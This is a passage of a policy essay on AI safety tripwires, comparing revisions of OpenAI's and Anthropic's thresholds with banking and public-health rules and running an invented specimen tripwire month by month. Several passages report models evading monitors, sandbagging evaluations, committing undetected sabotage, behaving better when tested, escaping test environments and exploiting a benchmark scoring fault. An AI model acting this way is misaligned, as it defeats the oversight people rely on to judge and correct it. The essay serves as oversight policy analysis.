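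One change made the tripwire more sensitive. In the 2023 version, a model reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", which perhaps no model will ever do. The 2025 version requires this only in many well-protected, critical systems. Under both versions, a model also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

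The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls this an escape hatch. The conditions, particularly the public announcement, are stricter than that phrase suggests, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them. If two companies had such a clause, each could respond to the other's reductions with smaller ones of its own, leaving both with weaker safeguards than either had planned.

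Fortune (2025) reports that some experts praised the 2025 version's clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, were worried. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examined which actions the text requires and which it only encourages or allows, and found no safeguard that it guarantees. An internal group advises on each model, but OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice.

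The first real trial came with GPT-6 Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face breach in July | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra; paused work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller ones continued; promised to revise the framework |
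| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

The framework called for a "halt", but OpenAI's plan was closer to a slowdown, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes pausing only the activities that fell short of the company's stricter controls. By the time OpenAI officially rated Astra Critical, it had restarted the large run and considered the safeguards finished, so it never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards.

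OpenAI can defend this by pointing to the text, which required a halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it spent August specifying them. The safeguards were also expensive. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also seems to have rated the model fairly. It could have used tests by the security firm Irregular, in which Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, as an excuse for a lower rating. In its announcements, OpenAI did not invoke the clause about rivals.

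OpenAI wrote the standard for Astra when it already had the model, and then decided that the model met it. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model. The improvement is large, but no earlier document stated whether 91.5% would be enough. The same post reports that Astra never attacked decoy targets that the previous model attacked in 56% of tests. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. This weakens the evidence from the decoys, because a model may behave better when there are signs that it is being tested.

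Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework now that models were reaching thresholds it had imagined in 2023. The 2025 version had promised an update before models reached those thresholds. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and added that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its practices. OpenAI had restarted its own large run a month earlier. A new internal model that began training on the day of the restart was soon setting records on OpenAI's benchmarks, so the pause had done little to hold back the next generation.

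### Telling correction from retreat

An outsider can check the timing of a change more easily than the motive. If designers change a threshold before anyone knows the reading, they can't be aiming at a particular result. WHO's revision of its phases meets this standard, but the change to its website does not. The timing of Anthropic's May 2025 edit looks especially bad. The policy had been in force for 611 days when Claude Opus 4 came out. If Anthropic had made its three revisions on random days in that period, the chance of at least one falling in the last eight days would be about 4%.

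Honest corrections also cluster near the threshold, though, because the engineers about to apply a standard are the people most likely to find that part of it is unworkable. A late change is a reason to examine the explanation more closely, especially whether the designers could have foreseen the problem. Few forecasters expected British unemployment to fall so fast while productivity stagnated, and the CDC set its 2021 thresholds before the Omicron variant appeared. By contrast, it was easy to predict in 2023 that some AI companies would refuse to promise a pause. Anthropic did predict it, which makes its change more honest but also means that nothing had happened since to show that the original promise was a mistake.

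Someone correcting a rule's errors should find some that made it too strict and some that made it too lax. If both kinds are equally likely, five independent corrections would all loosen the rule only about 3% of the time. A change that tightens one part while loosening another is therefore better evidence of good faith, provided the tightening affects the same danger. OpenAI's narrower definition of Critical made a halt more likely, so it is strong evidence of good faith. Anthropic's risk reports are valuable, but they don't serve the same purpose as the pause they replaced.

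It also matters who made the change and what they stood to lose. Members of the Monetary Policy Committee gained nothing personally from keeping interest rates low, and the Bank published their votes and reasons. The CDC had no money at stake but answered to a president who wanted the restrictions to end. Both AI companies would have borne the cost of the response they were changing.

| Change | Could designers have foreseen the reason? | Did it tighten anything? | Who decided? | Before the reading was known? | Verdict |
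|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England drops 7%, 2014 | Hardly | No | Independent committee | No | Correction of a bad indicator |
| WHO revises its phases, 2009 | Yes, in a planned review | Clearer conditions for spread | WHO and outside experts | Yes | Correction |
| WHO edits its website, 2009 | Yes | No, the conditions for a declaration stayed the same | WHO staff | No | Correction, badly handled |
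| CDC changes its levels, 2022 | Partly | Yes, for counties with full hospitals | The agency | No | Mostly correction, with convenient timing |
| Anthropic narrows its security standard, 2025 | Yes | No | The company | No | Small retreat |
| Anthropic drops the pause, 2026 | Yes, and it gave warning | Disclosure, but not the limit on development | The company | No | Retreat, openly announced |
| OpenAI rewrites its framework, 2025 | Partly | Yes, the Critical level for cybersecurity | The company | Yes, for Critical | Mixed |
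| OpenAI settles its response to Astra, 2026 | Yes, it had promised an update | Yes, security and monitoring | The company | No | Threshold kept, response softened |

The verdicts are about good faith, and a retreat can still be the right decision. If pausing alone really would have handed the lead to less careful companies, Anthropic was wrong to make its promise in 2023 and right to drop it in 2026. A panel can also be too strict. If it had required every change to pass all four questions, it would have rejected the Bank of England's, and the Bank would have had to keep using 7% after that number had stopped being a useful guide to the economy.

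Whether critics suspect that a threshold was made too easy or too hard to reach also depends on who pays for the response. Governments had to buy the vaccines, so WHO's critics thought it had made the alarm too easy to raise. Anthropic's and OpenAI's critics worry that the companies will make a halt too hard to trigger, because it would cost them money while everyone else bears the danger. A test for loosening alone would have missed the complaint against WHO. The four questions work in both cases if "tighten" means any change that goes against the interest of whoever made it.

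## Making a tripwire hard to redefine

Outsiders can question a changed threshold, but usually only after the change is in force. A designer can act earlier by making it slow, public or difficult to loosen the rule. The aim is to allow a change when someone has a good reason for it, but to make it hard for someone who only wants to avoid a pause.

### Restraints on changing a threshold

The weakest restraint is a duty to comply or explain. Since the 1990s, British listed companies have had to follow a code of good governance or explain why they don't. Economists who studied 245 of these companies between 1998 and 2004 found that those that departed from the code often gave generic explanations.

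The duty to explain a change is stronger if a court can reject the explanation. In 1981 the US road safety agency withdrew a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency in 1983, partly because the agency hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. California's SB 53 applies a weaker version of the duty to AI. A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it can do so after the change takes effect, and nobody has to approve the reasons.

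It helps more if the measurement comes from a body that wouldn't be harmed by a pause. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) complained that Google alone had decided how to set its threshold, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next. They want governments, universities and civil society to help choose thresholds as well as check them, and they doubt the independence of industry bodies that leading developers fund almost entirely.

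In 2010 Britain gave responsibility for forecasting its public finances to a new Office for Budget Responsibility, because finance ministers had been too optimistic. In September 2022 the government avoided this check by not asking for a forecast before it announced £45 billion of tax cuts. Investors sold British government bonds so fast that the Bank of England had to intervene. Since 2024 the law has required the office to assess any very large package, whether or not the minister asks. A government can also dismiss the person who does the measuring, as President Trump did in August 2025 when he fired the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after the bureau reported weak job growth.

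A delay before any loosening of a tripwire takes effect removes much of the benefit of a last-minute change. Under the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, a change in congressional pay can't take effect until after the next House election. But when the states ratified the amendment in 1992, a 1989 law already provided for automatic yearly pay adjustments. A federal appeals court let the yearly increases continue because they didn't require a new law.

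Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. If loosening had required 90 days' notice, Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard or hold the release until 12 August. But a notice period works only if it is longer than the time between a company foreseeing that it will reach a tripwire and reaching it. At 29 points a year on the capabilities index, models gain about 7 points in 90 days, so a company that foresees the problem from 10 points away can still change the rule in time.

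A freeze deals with that by banning changes once the indicator is within a set distance of the threshold. The closest real example measures that distance in time. Federal law bars American states from running systematic programmes to remove people from voter rolls in the 90 days before a federal election. In August 2024, exactly 90 days before the election, Virginia's governor ordered daily checks for non-citizens, and the state removed about 1,600 people. It argued that it had removed them individually, not systematically. Two courts disagreed, but six days before the election the Supreme Court let the removals stand.

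If an AI tripwire's threshold froze once a model scored within 10 index points of it, the freeze would begin about four months before a model was likely to cross. The freeze should also cover the testing method, or a company that can't move the threshold will change the test and call that a technical correction. It should ban only changes that loosen the tripwire, so that engineers can still close a loophole they find at the last minute.

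A stronger restraint is to make the response automatic unless a higher body votes it down in public. The European Union adopted this for its deficit limits in 2011, after France and Germany had ignored them in 2003. Finance ministers previously had to vote for a fine, but now a fine the European Commission proposes takes effect unless a large majority of them rejects it within ten days. In 2016 Spain and Portugal became liable for fines of up to 0.2% of GDP, but the Commission recommended cancelling them, so the ministers never had to defend a vote against the fines. The EU still hadn't fined any country for its deficit when it rewrote the rules in 2024.

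The same device worked much better for closing American military bases. An independent commission draws up a list, and once the president approves it, the closures go ahead unless Congress rejects the whole list within 45 days. Congress never rejected a list in the four rounds between 1991 and 2005, although every closure eliminated jobs in some member's district. It has since refused the Pentagon's requests for further rounds. An AI tripwire would avoid both weaknesses if an evaluator's published reading started the response without an official having to propose it or a legislature having to authorise each use.

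A law is the strongest of these restraints on a company, because the board can rewrite company policy but not the law. It does less to restrain the legislature, which can amend it. In 1985, Congress set falling limits on the federal deficit, backed by automatic spending cuts. The limit for 1988 was $108 billion. In 1987, with the deficit heading well above that, Congress raised the limit to $144 billion, and in 1990 it replaced the whole system.

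Even a limit written into a constitution can be loosened. Changing Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing requires a two-thirds vote in both houses of parliament. In March 2025 the outgoing parliament exempted most defence spending from the limit, a week before a new parliament met in which the AfD and the Left together had enough seats to block the change. The two-thirds rule didn't prevent the exemption, but it forced the parties behind it to bargain with the Greens, who demanded €100 billion for climate spending in return for their votes.

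### Basel reciprocity

A threshold also comes under pressure when the activity it limits can move elsewhere. Between 1998 and 2007, British regulators set capital requirements bank by bank. When they raised a bank's requirement, that bank lent less, but British branches of foreign banks, which the requirements didn't cover, replaced about a third of the lost lending. Domestic banks could then argue that the rule only moved business to their competitors.

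The Basel reciprocity rule for the countercyclical capital buffer answers that complaint by following the loan instead of the lender. A bank's buffer rate is an average of the rates in all the countries where it lends to private borrowers, weighted by how much of its lending is in each:

bank's buffer rate = Σ (share of its private lending in country i × buffer rate in country i)

Suppose an American bank does 80% of its lending at home, where the buffer rate is zero, and the other 20% in Britain and Sweden, where it is 2%. The bank's own rate is 0.2 × 2% = 0.4%. If it has $400 billion of risk-weighted assets, it must hold an extra $1.6 billion in capital. The Federal Reserve has never raised its own buffer, but its rules require large American banks to hold the buffers that other countries set. A bank can't avoid these buffers by moving its headquarters, because they depend on where its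 borrowers are.

Foreign regulators have to match a country's buffer rate only up to 2.5%, though the country may set a higher rate for its own banks. Norway and Denmark have both raised their rates to 2.5%. Reciprocity also applies to cuts, so when Sweden and Britain lowered their rates in March 2020, foreign banks' requirements on loans there fell too. The main gap is that reciprocity covers only banks, so insurers and investment funds can lend to the same borrowers without a buffer.

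The rule has held up partly because it requires little change. Banks already report where their borrowers are, each has a home regulator with power over its capital, and matching another country's buffer adds only a fraction of a percentage point to a bank's total capital requirement.

### What an AI version would need

The closest equivalent in AI to following the loan would be following the chips. If one country limited research compute, the home countries of foreign companies would enforce the same limit on any data centre those companies used there. They would also have to stop companies from moving the work elsewhere. The Basel rules don't need to address this because a mortgage in Stockholm can't move to Texas. Countries with few data centres could contribute little except control over sales, which wouldn't affect models that companies use only internally.

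A country that matched a foreign pause could also lose its lead in AI, a much greater loss than the small profit a bank gives up by matching a foreign capital buffer. A cap like Basel's might make the obligation tolerable. For example, countries could agree to enforce each other's waiting periods for up to 30 days and make anything longer voluntary. Each country would need to verify the others' compliance, so audits of compute would have to satisfy a rival government, which is harder than satisfying one's own.

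Lifland and colleagues think it may be good to start with domestic rules and extend them later. They expect slower American development to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. China would then partly match an American slowdown without an agreement, but only to the extent that its progress depends on American work.

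An agreement among companies would need antitrust clearance. In the United States, companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, but a favourable answer doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. A pacing agreement under the Act would need the administration's support.

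### What exists at the end of 2026

Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as it promised in September, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps across the industry. Companies signed the accord, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.)

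Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before the deadline for settling what those auditors should check. The accord could lead to independent measurement, but it doesn't commit any company to stop development at a particular reading. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that legislation should require independent monitors at every AI company.

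Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had binding powers to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

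The AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower its compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. This makes the threshold easy to keep up to date, but the same procedure applies to loosening it as to tightening it. A company whose model is above the threshold can also argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Under the code of practice that most large developers have signed, each company defines how much risk is acceptable.

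The first test of these powers may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the EU can do little about a dangerous model until a company puts it on the market.

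California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. The United States has no federal equivalent yet.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

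The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets safety thresholds | Mostly companies; no binding federal standards | The regulator, as conditions for a licence | The government, as standards that models must meet |
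| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who may change the thresholds | Companies, for their own; under the July version, the regulator for the compute threshold | Presumably the regulator | Presumably the regulator |
| What happens if nobody decides | Release goes ahead | The model stays unreleased | Release goes ahead if the model meets the standards |
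| Can the government limit the growth of capabilities? | No | Only indirectly, by refusing a release | Yes |

The July version of FRONTIER applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and let the regulator adjust that figure by rule. This power is useful because better algorithms are making 10²⁶ obsolete, but a regulator under pressure could raise the figure to exempt more models. Congress could prevent that by letting the regulator lower the figure by rule and reserving any increase for itself. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) also lists "catastrophic-risk thresholds" among the things that companies would have to cover in their own published frameworks. Outside verifiers could check whether a company was following its framework, but the company could write a looser threshold into it.

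MONITOR comes closest to a response that takes effect by default. A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the model would stay unreleased if an official hesitated. But the approval Hashim and colleagues describe applies to release, not internal use.

Only SAFE AI deals with that directly. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on inputs such as compute. It could also require a stated level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. If companies propose the bounds themselves, the centre will need to reject lax ones, or the bounds will become another set of company thresholds.

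Most of SAFE AI would take effect only after 18 months. At the recent rate, models would gain about 43 points on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index in that time, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until the summer of 2028. By then, Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), says this power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A tripwire should trigger before the danger is immediate.

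### The case against locking thresholds in

Making a threshold hard to change does harm if the threshold is wrong. Since 1972 American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000. The figure was never adjusted for inflation, which has cut its real value by more than 80%, and by 2023 banks were filing over 20 million reports a year, mostly about ordinary customers. An AI compute threshold becomes too loose over time instead of too strict, but a capability threshold could err in either direction. If a bad test halted an entire industry and nobody could correct it for a year, support for tripwires would probably not survive.

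Entrenchment can also serve the companies a law is supposed to restrain. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The bill would also have let AI companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results, and would have overridden some state laws.

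Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model, and that passing a weak law could prevent a stronger one later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic replied that the draft contained proposals it had openly supported since June, but promised to revise the bill after the backlash. Amodei's November essay says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let federal law override state law only on the specific points it already covers.

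A floor answers this objection well because it limits loosening but allows anything stricter. High fixed costs could also protect large companies from new competitors. FRONTIER's sponsors tried to avoid that by basing its duties on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

A government could also abuse the power to stop AI development, by punishing a company it dislikes or keeping the best models for itself. If a firm rule lets officials order a halt only after an independent body publishes a reading above the threshold, they can't easily single out one company, and a court can check whether they followed the rule. Companies lose this protection if the same officials can appoint and dismiss the people who take the reading.

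People may also stop measuring when a bad reading has automatic consequences, as the British government did in 2022. A rule can remove the temptation by treating a missing or late reading as above the threshold. Governments also seem more willing to punish false figures than to enforce painful limits. The EU never fined a country for its deficit under the 2011 rules, but it fined Spain €19 million in 2015 for misreporting one region's deficit, and Austria €27 million in 2018 for a similar offence.

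A sunset clause, which makes a rule expire on a set date, limits how long a wrong threshold can last. But it also lets opponents end the rule by doing nothing. In 1994 Congress banned some semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. A sunset suits the parts of a law that are risky to keep. For instance, the Obernolte and Trahan draft in June would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

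The tripwire's numerical threshold could expire without ending the duty to stop. If nobody had agreed on a new compute threshold after a year, for example, the old one could automatically fall by a factor of four, which is between the two estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient. Companies would then have a reason to take part in the review instead of stalling it.

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 sets a schedule for decisions and lists the grounds for revising them. The government sets a limit on emissions for each five-year period about 12 years before the period begins. It may alter a limit only if the circumstances behind it have changed significantly, and it must first get advice from an independent committee. In 2014 the government reviewed the limit for 2023 to 2027, which some ministers thought too strict. The committee found no change that would justify loosening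 it, and the government kept it. Tightening has been easier, as in 2019, when Parliament raised the target for 2050 from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero. Parliament can still repeal the Act like any ordinary law, and the Conservative Party promised in October 2025 to do so.

Drafters could allow an AI tripwire to be loosened on similar grounds, such as when an outside body confirms an error in the test, a different kind of measurement provides evidence that the indicator no longer tracks the danger, or a new safeguard survives outside attempts to defeat it. Pressure from competitors is the ground companies are most likely to want. If the drafters accept it, someone other than the company should decide whether a rival's conduct meets the conditions, whereas OpenAI's clause leaves that decision to OpenAI.

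## A specimen tripwire, run month by month

The tripwire here is an illustration that nobody has proposed. It is meant for one danger, AI that can do AI research without human researchers. The starting values and growth rates come from figures published in late 2026, but the companies and readings in the trial run are invented.

### The specification

The main indicator is a capability index built like the ECI. On Anthropic's version, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179 and the company's best internal model scores 186. Scores have been rising by 29 points a year, or 2.4 a month. The cross-check is the time horizon, which Faisal puts at about a working week for recent models, doubling every 3.6 months.

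Suppose that Fable 5.2 has a horizon of 40 hours and that the danger begins at 330 hours, about two months of full-time work. That is three doublings away, or 11 months, during which the index would gain about 27 points. The danger level on the index is therefore 206.

On these figures, one doubling of the horizon corresponds to 8.7 index points, compared with about 5 in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* at its launch. Anthropic's different scale may explain part of the gap, but the relationship between the horizon and the index may also have changed, so the specification sets separate thresholds for each indicator.

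The red threshold, which triggers a pause, has to allow for delay and measurement error. The index would gain about 7 points during a two-month delay at one and a half times the recent rate, the top of METR's range. Allowing another 3 points for error puts the threshold at 206 − 7 − 3 = 196. The calculation uses the faster rate as a precaution because Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, expects the speed-up to compound.

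| Part | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Main indicator | Index score of each company's strongest model, released or not, on one fixed edition | Adding models or benchmarks can change old scores |
| Cross-check | 50% time horizon on private software tasks | A specialised model can score low on a general index |
| Amber | 190 points or 90 hours | Leaves about ten weeks before red at the recent rate |
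| Red | 196 points or 150 hours | Leaves room for delay and error below the danger level |
| Confirmation | One reading is enough for amber. A red reading stops new training runs and new internal uses for 14 days while evaluators look for errors and repeat both tests. If both are red, a pause follows. If only one is, that model stays out of research | A halt needs stronger evidence than a slowdown |
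| Margin for delay | Two months' growth | A month between readings, two weeks to test, and two weeks for restarts |
| Amber response | A 60-day wait before a new model may help with research, and a 15% cap on compute for capability research | Slows progress at a bearable cost if the alarm is false |
| Red response | A pause for that company and any other covered company within 5 points of it | The company that finds the danger doesn't lose its lead to a domestic rival |
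| Release rule | After at least 90 days, outside experts must have failed to steal the model in a 30-day attempt, and monitors must catch 95 of 100 planted acts of sabotage. The company then returns to amber, with red set 3 points above the model that passed | The score won't fall during a pause, so the safeguards have to improve |
| Measuring body | An independent evaluator, funded by a levy on all the companies, tests every new model before internal use and monthly after that. A missing reading counts as red | No company gains by refusing a test |
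| Deciding body | None is needed to start a response. A majority of five commissioners may tighten one, or lift a pause once the company passes both tests. Easing a response in any other way takes four public votes | If the commissioners can't agree, the response continues |
| Amendments | Tightening takes effect at once. Loosening takes six months' notice and may not happen while any company is within 10 points of red | A company can't move the threshold as it approaches |

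The leading company starts at 186, so the freeze on loosening applies from the first day.

The evaluators test the underlying model without its safeguards, because refusals would lower a model's score even if it were just as useful for research inside the company. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

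Using the same edition of each test throughout also keeps earlier results comparable with later ones. When METR (2026) changed its tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available.

No existing organisation quite fits the role of the measuring body. METR has limited capacity and doesn't promise to test every important model. Epoch AI publishes its code, so outsiders can recompute the index, but Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, and researchers there helped write it. The cross-check also needs better tests. METR warned in May that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it then used. It has since added much longer tasks, but their human completion times are partly estimates.

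### Twelve months of readings

The rule covers the companies Alder and Birch. Cedar is a rival in a country that has not joined, and it starts six months behind Alder. Evaluators can only estimate Cedar's score from the models it releases.

| Month | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186, 65 hours | 178, 35 hours | 172 | None |
| 2 | 197, 80 hours | 181, 45 hours | 174 | False alarm |
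| 3 | 191, 100 hours | 183, 55 hours | 177 | Alder reaches amber |
| 4 | 192, 160 hours | 186, 65 hours | 179 | Alder's indicators disagree |
| 5 | 193, 165 hours | 188, 80 hours | 182 | Alder asks to change the test |
| 6 | 194, 170 hours | 198, 175 hours | 184 | Birch skips amber |
| 7 | Paused | Paused | 187 | None |
| 8 | Paused | Paused | 189 | Vote on easing the pause |
| 9 to 11 | Paused | Paused | 191 to 196 | Safeguard tests |
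| 12 | Paused | Decision due | 199 | Vote on ending Birch's pause |

In month 2 Alder's index score is 9 points above its trend. The 14-day hold starts automatically, and the evaluators find that the model exploited a fault in the scoring of one group of benchmarks. They publish the corrected score of 188 next to the original and end the hold. Alder has lost two weeks of new training to a false alarm. Dismissing a correct reading as an error would be a more serious mistake, and it is tempting when the cross-check is as low as 80 hours.

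Alder reaches amber on both indicators in month 3, and the wait and the compute cap begin without a vote. If Alder's share was 64% before the cap, its compute for capability research falls by a factor of 4.3. In Cotra's simple model, labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so researchers find better algorithms at a rate proportional to the square root of experiment compute. That rate roughly halves, and the trial run assumes that Alder's progress also halves, to 1.2 points a month. If the danger level is much higher than 206, Alder gains nothing from the lost progress.

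In month 4 Alder finishes a model specialised in long research tasks. It scores 192 on the index, which normally corresponds to a horizon of about 110 hours, but its measured horizon is 160 hours. Repeat tests give similar results, so the evaluators bar the model from research while Alder's other work continues under amber. Alder objects that benchmarks exaggerate models' ability to do real work. It cites the gap Naam found between extrapolated horizons and those for OpenAI's own work, and a larger gap at Google, where the extrapolated figure was 41 times the internal one. If Alder is right, it has lost a useful tool for no reason, but if the 160-hour measurement is right, Alder should have stopped training too, and the rule lets it continue for two more months.

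A month later Alder is only 3 points below red on the index, and it asks the evaluators to cap task length at eight hours. Its argument is reasonable, because the human times for long tasks are more often guesses, as Cotra acknowledges. But METR (2026) found that such a cap lowers 50% horizons by 10% to 15%, which would take Alder's reading from 165 hours to between 140 and 149, just below red. Accounting for failed human attempts is also defensible, but ErnestScribbler found that it raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which would put Alder above 210 hours.

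The freeze forbids the change, so the evaluators refuse it and publish Alder's argument. If the long tasks are misleading, the rule will keep a bad test in force for as long as any company stays near the threshold.

Birch's new model scores 198 in month 6, ten points more than its last one. Real models have made jumps of about this size. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5 two and a half months earlier, which is a difference of about 11 points at the specimen's conversion rate. The hold starts at once, and repeat tests confirm that both indicators are red. Birch must pause, and so must Alder, which is only 4 points behind. If the pause is a mistake, two companies lose months of work, although their customers keep the models they already use. The margin could also have been too small. The same jump from 195 would have taken Birch to 205, one point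 short of the danger level.

By month 8 Cedar has reached an estimated 189 and shows no sign of stopping. Alder and Birch ask the commission to let them resume at amber. The commission votes three to two in favor, one vote short of the four required, so the pause continues. The country gives up its lead in AI if the pause is unnecessary. Even if it is necessary, it only prevents the two domestic companies from getting there before Cedar and gives the government time to negotiate, without restraining Cedar itself.

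Both companies withstand the attempts to steal their models. Birch's monitors catch 96 of the 100 planted acts of sabotage, but Alder's catch only 88. In month 12 the commission votes to return Birch to amber, with its red threshold now at 201, while Alder stays paused. At Alder's earlier rate under amber, Birch would reach 201 in two and a half months. It could get there sooner, because it returns with about two-thirds more compute than before the pause if its total has been growing by 180% a year.

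Cedar's estimated score overtakes Birch's in the same month, which gives the commissioners a reason to lift the pause whether or not Birch is safe. They can't lower the pass mark, but the test may be too easy. Even if the planted cases are realistic, four misses in 100 are consistent with a true miss rate of nearly 10%.

### Fully automatic and fully discretionary versions

Suppose two other countries get the same readings for the first six months. In one, any red reading on either indicator automatically starts a pause that ends only when the company passes the safeguard tests, and nobody may correct a reading or make an exception. In the other, commissioners see every reading but decide by simple majority, with no default response. They wait whenever the evidence is disputed, much as bank regulators often did with the capital buffer.

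| Month | Specimen | Automatic | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Alder stops new work for two weeks | Alder pauses | Officials wait for the check |
| 3 | Alder slows down | Alder stays paused | Officials wait for another reading |
| 4 | One model stays out of research | Alder stays paused | Officials accept the evidence from real work |
| 5 | Evaluators refuse the new test | Nobody can consider the request | Officials allow the new test |
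| 6 | Both companies pause | Birch also pauses | Only Birch pauses |
| 8 | The pause continues | The pause continues | Birch resumes |
| 12 | Birch resumes at amber | Birch resumes at amber | Both companies are at about 208 |

The automatic rule gives a different result from the specimen in month 2, when Alder loses four extra months to a scoring fault. Alder's managers could fairly say that they stopped because of a software bug, and the publicity might lead to the rule being dropped. But if the danger had begun at Alder in month 4, the automatic rule, unlike the specimen, would have prevented it.

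The discretionary commission makes no obvious mistake until month 5, and it handles the false alarm better than the automatic rule. Each delay has a respectable reason. But if unrestrained progress continues at 2.4 points a month, both companies pass the danger level by month 12.

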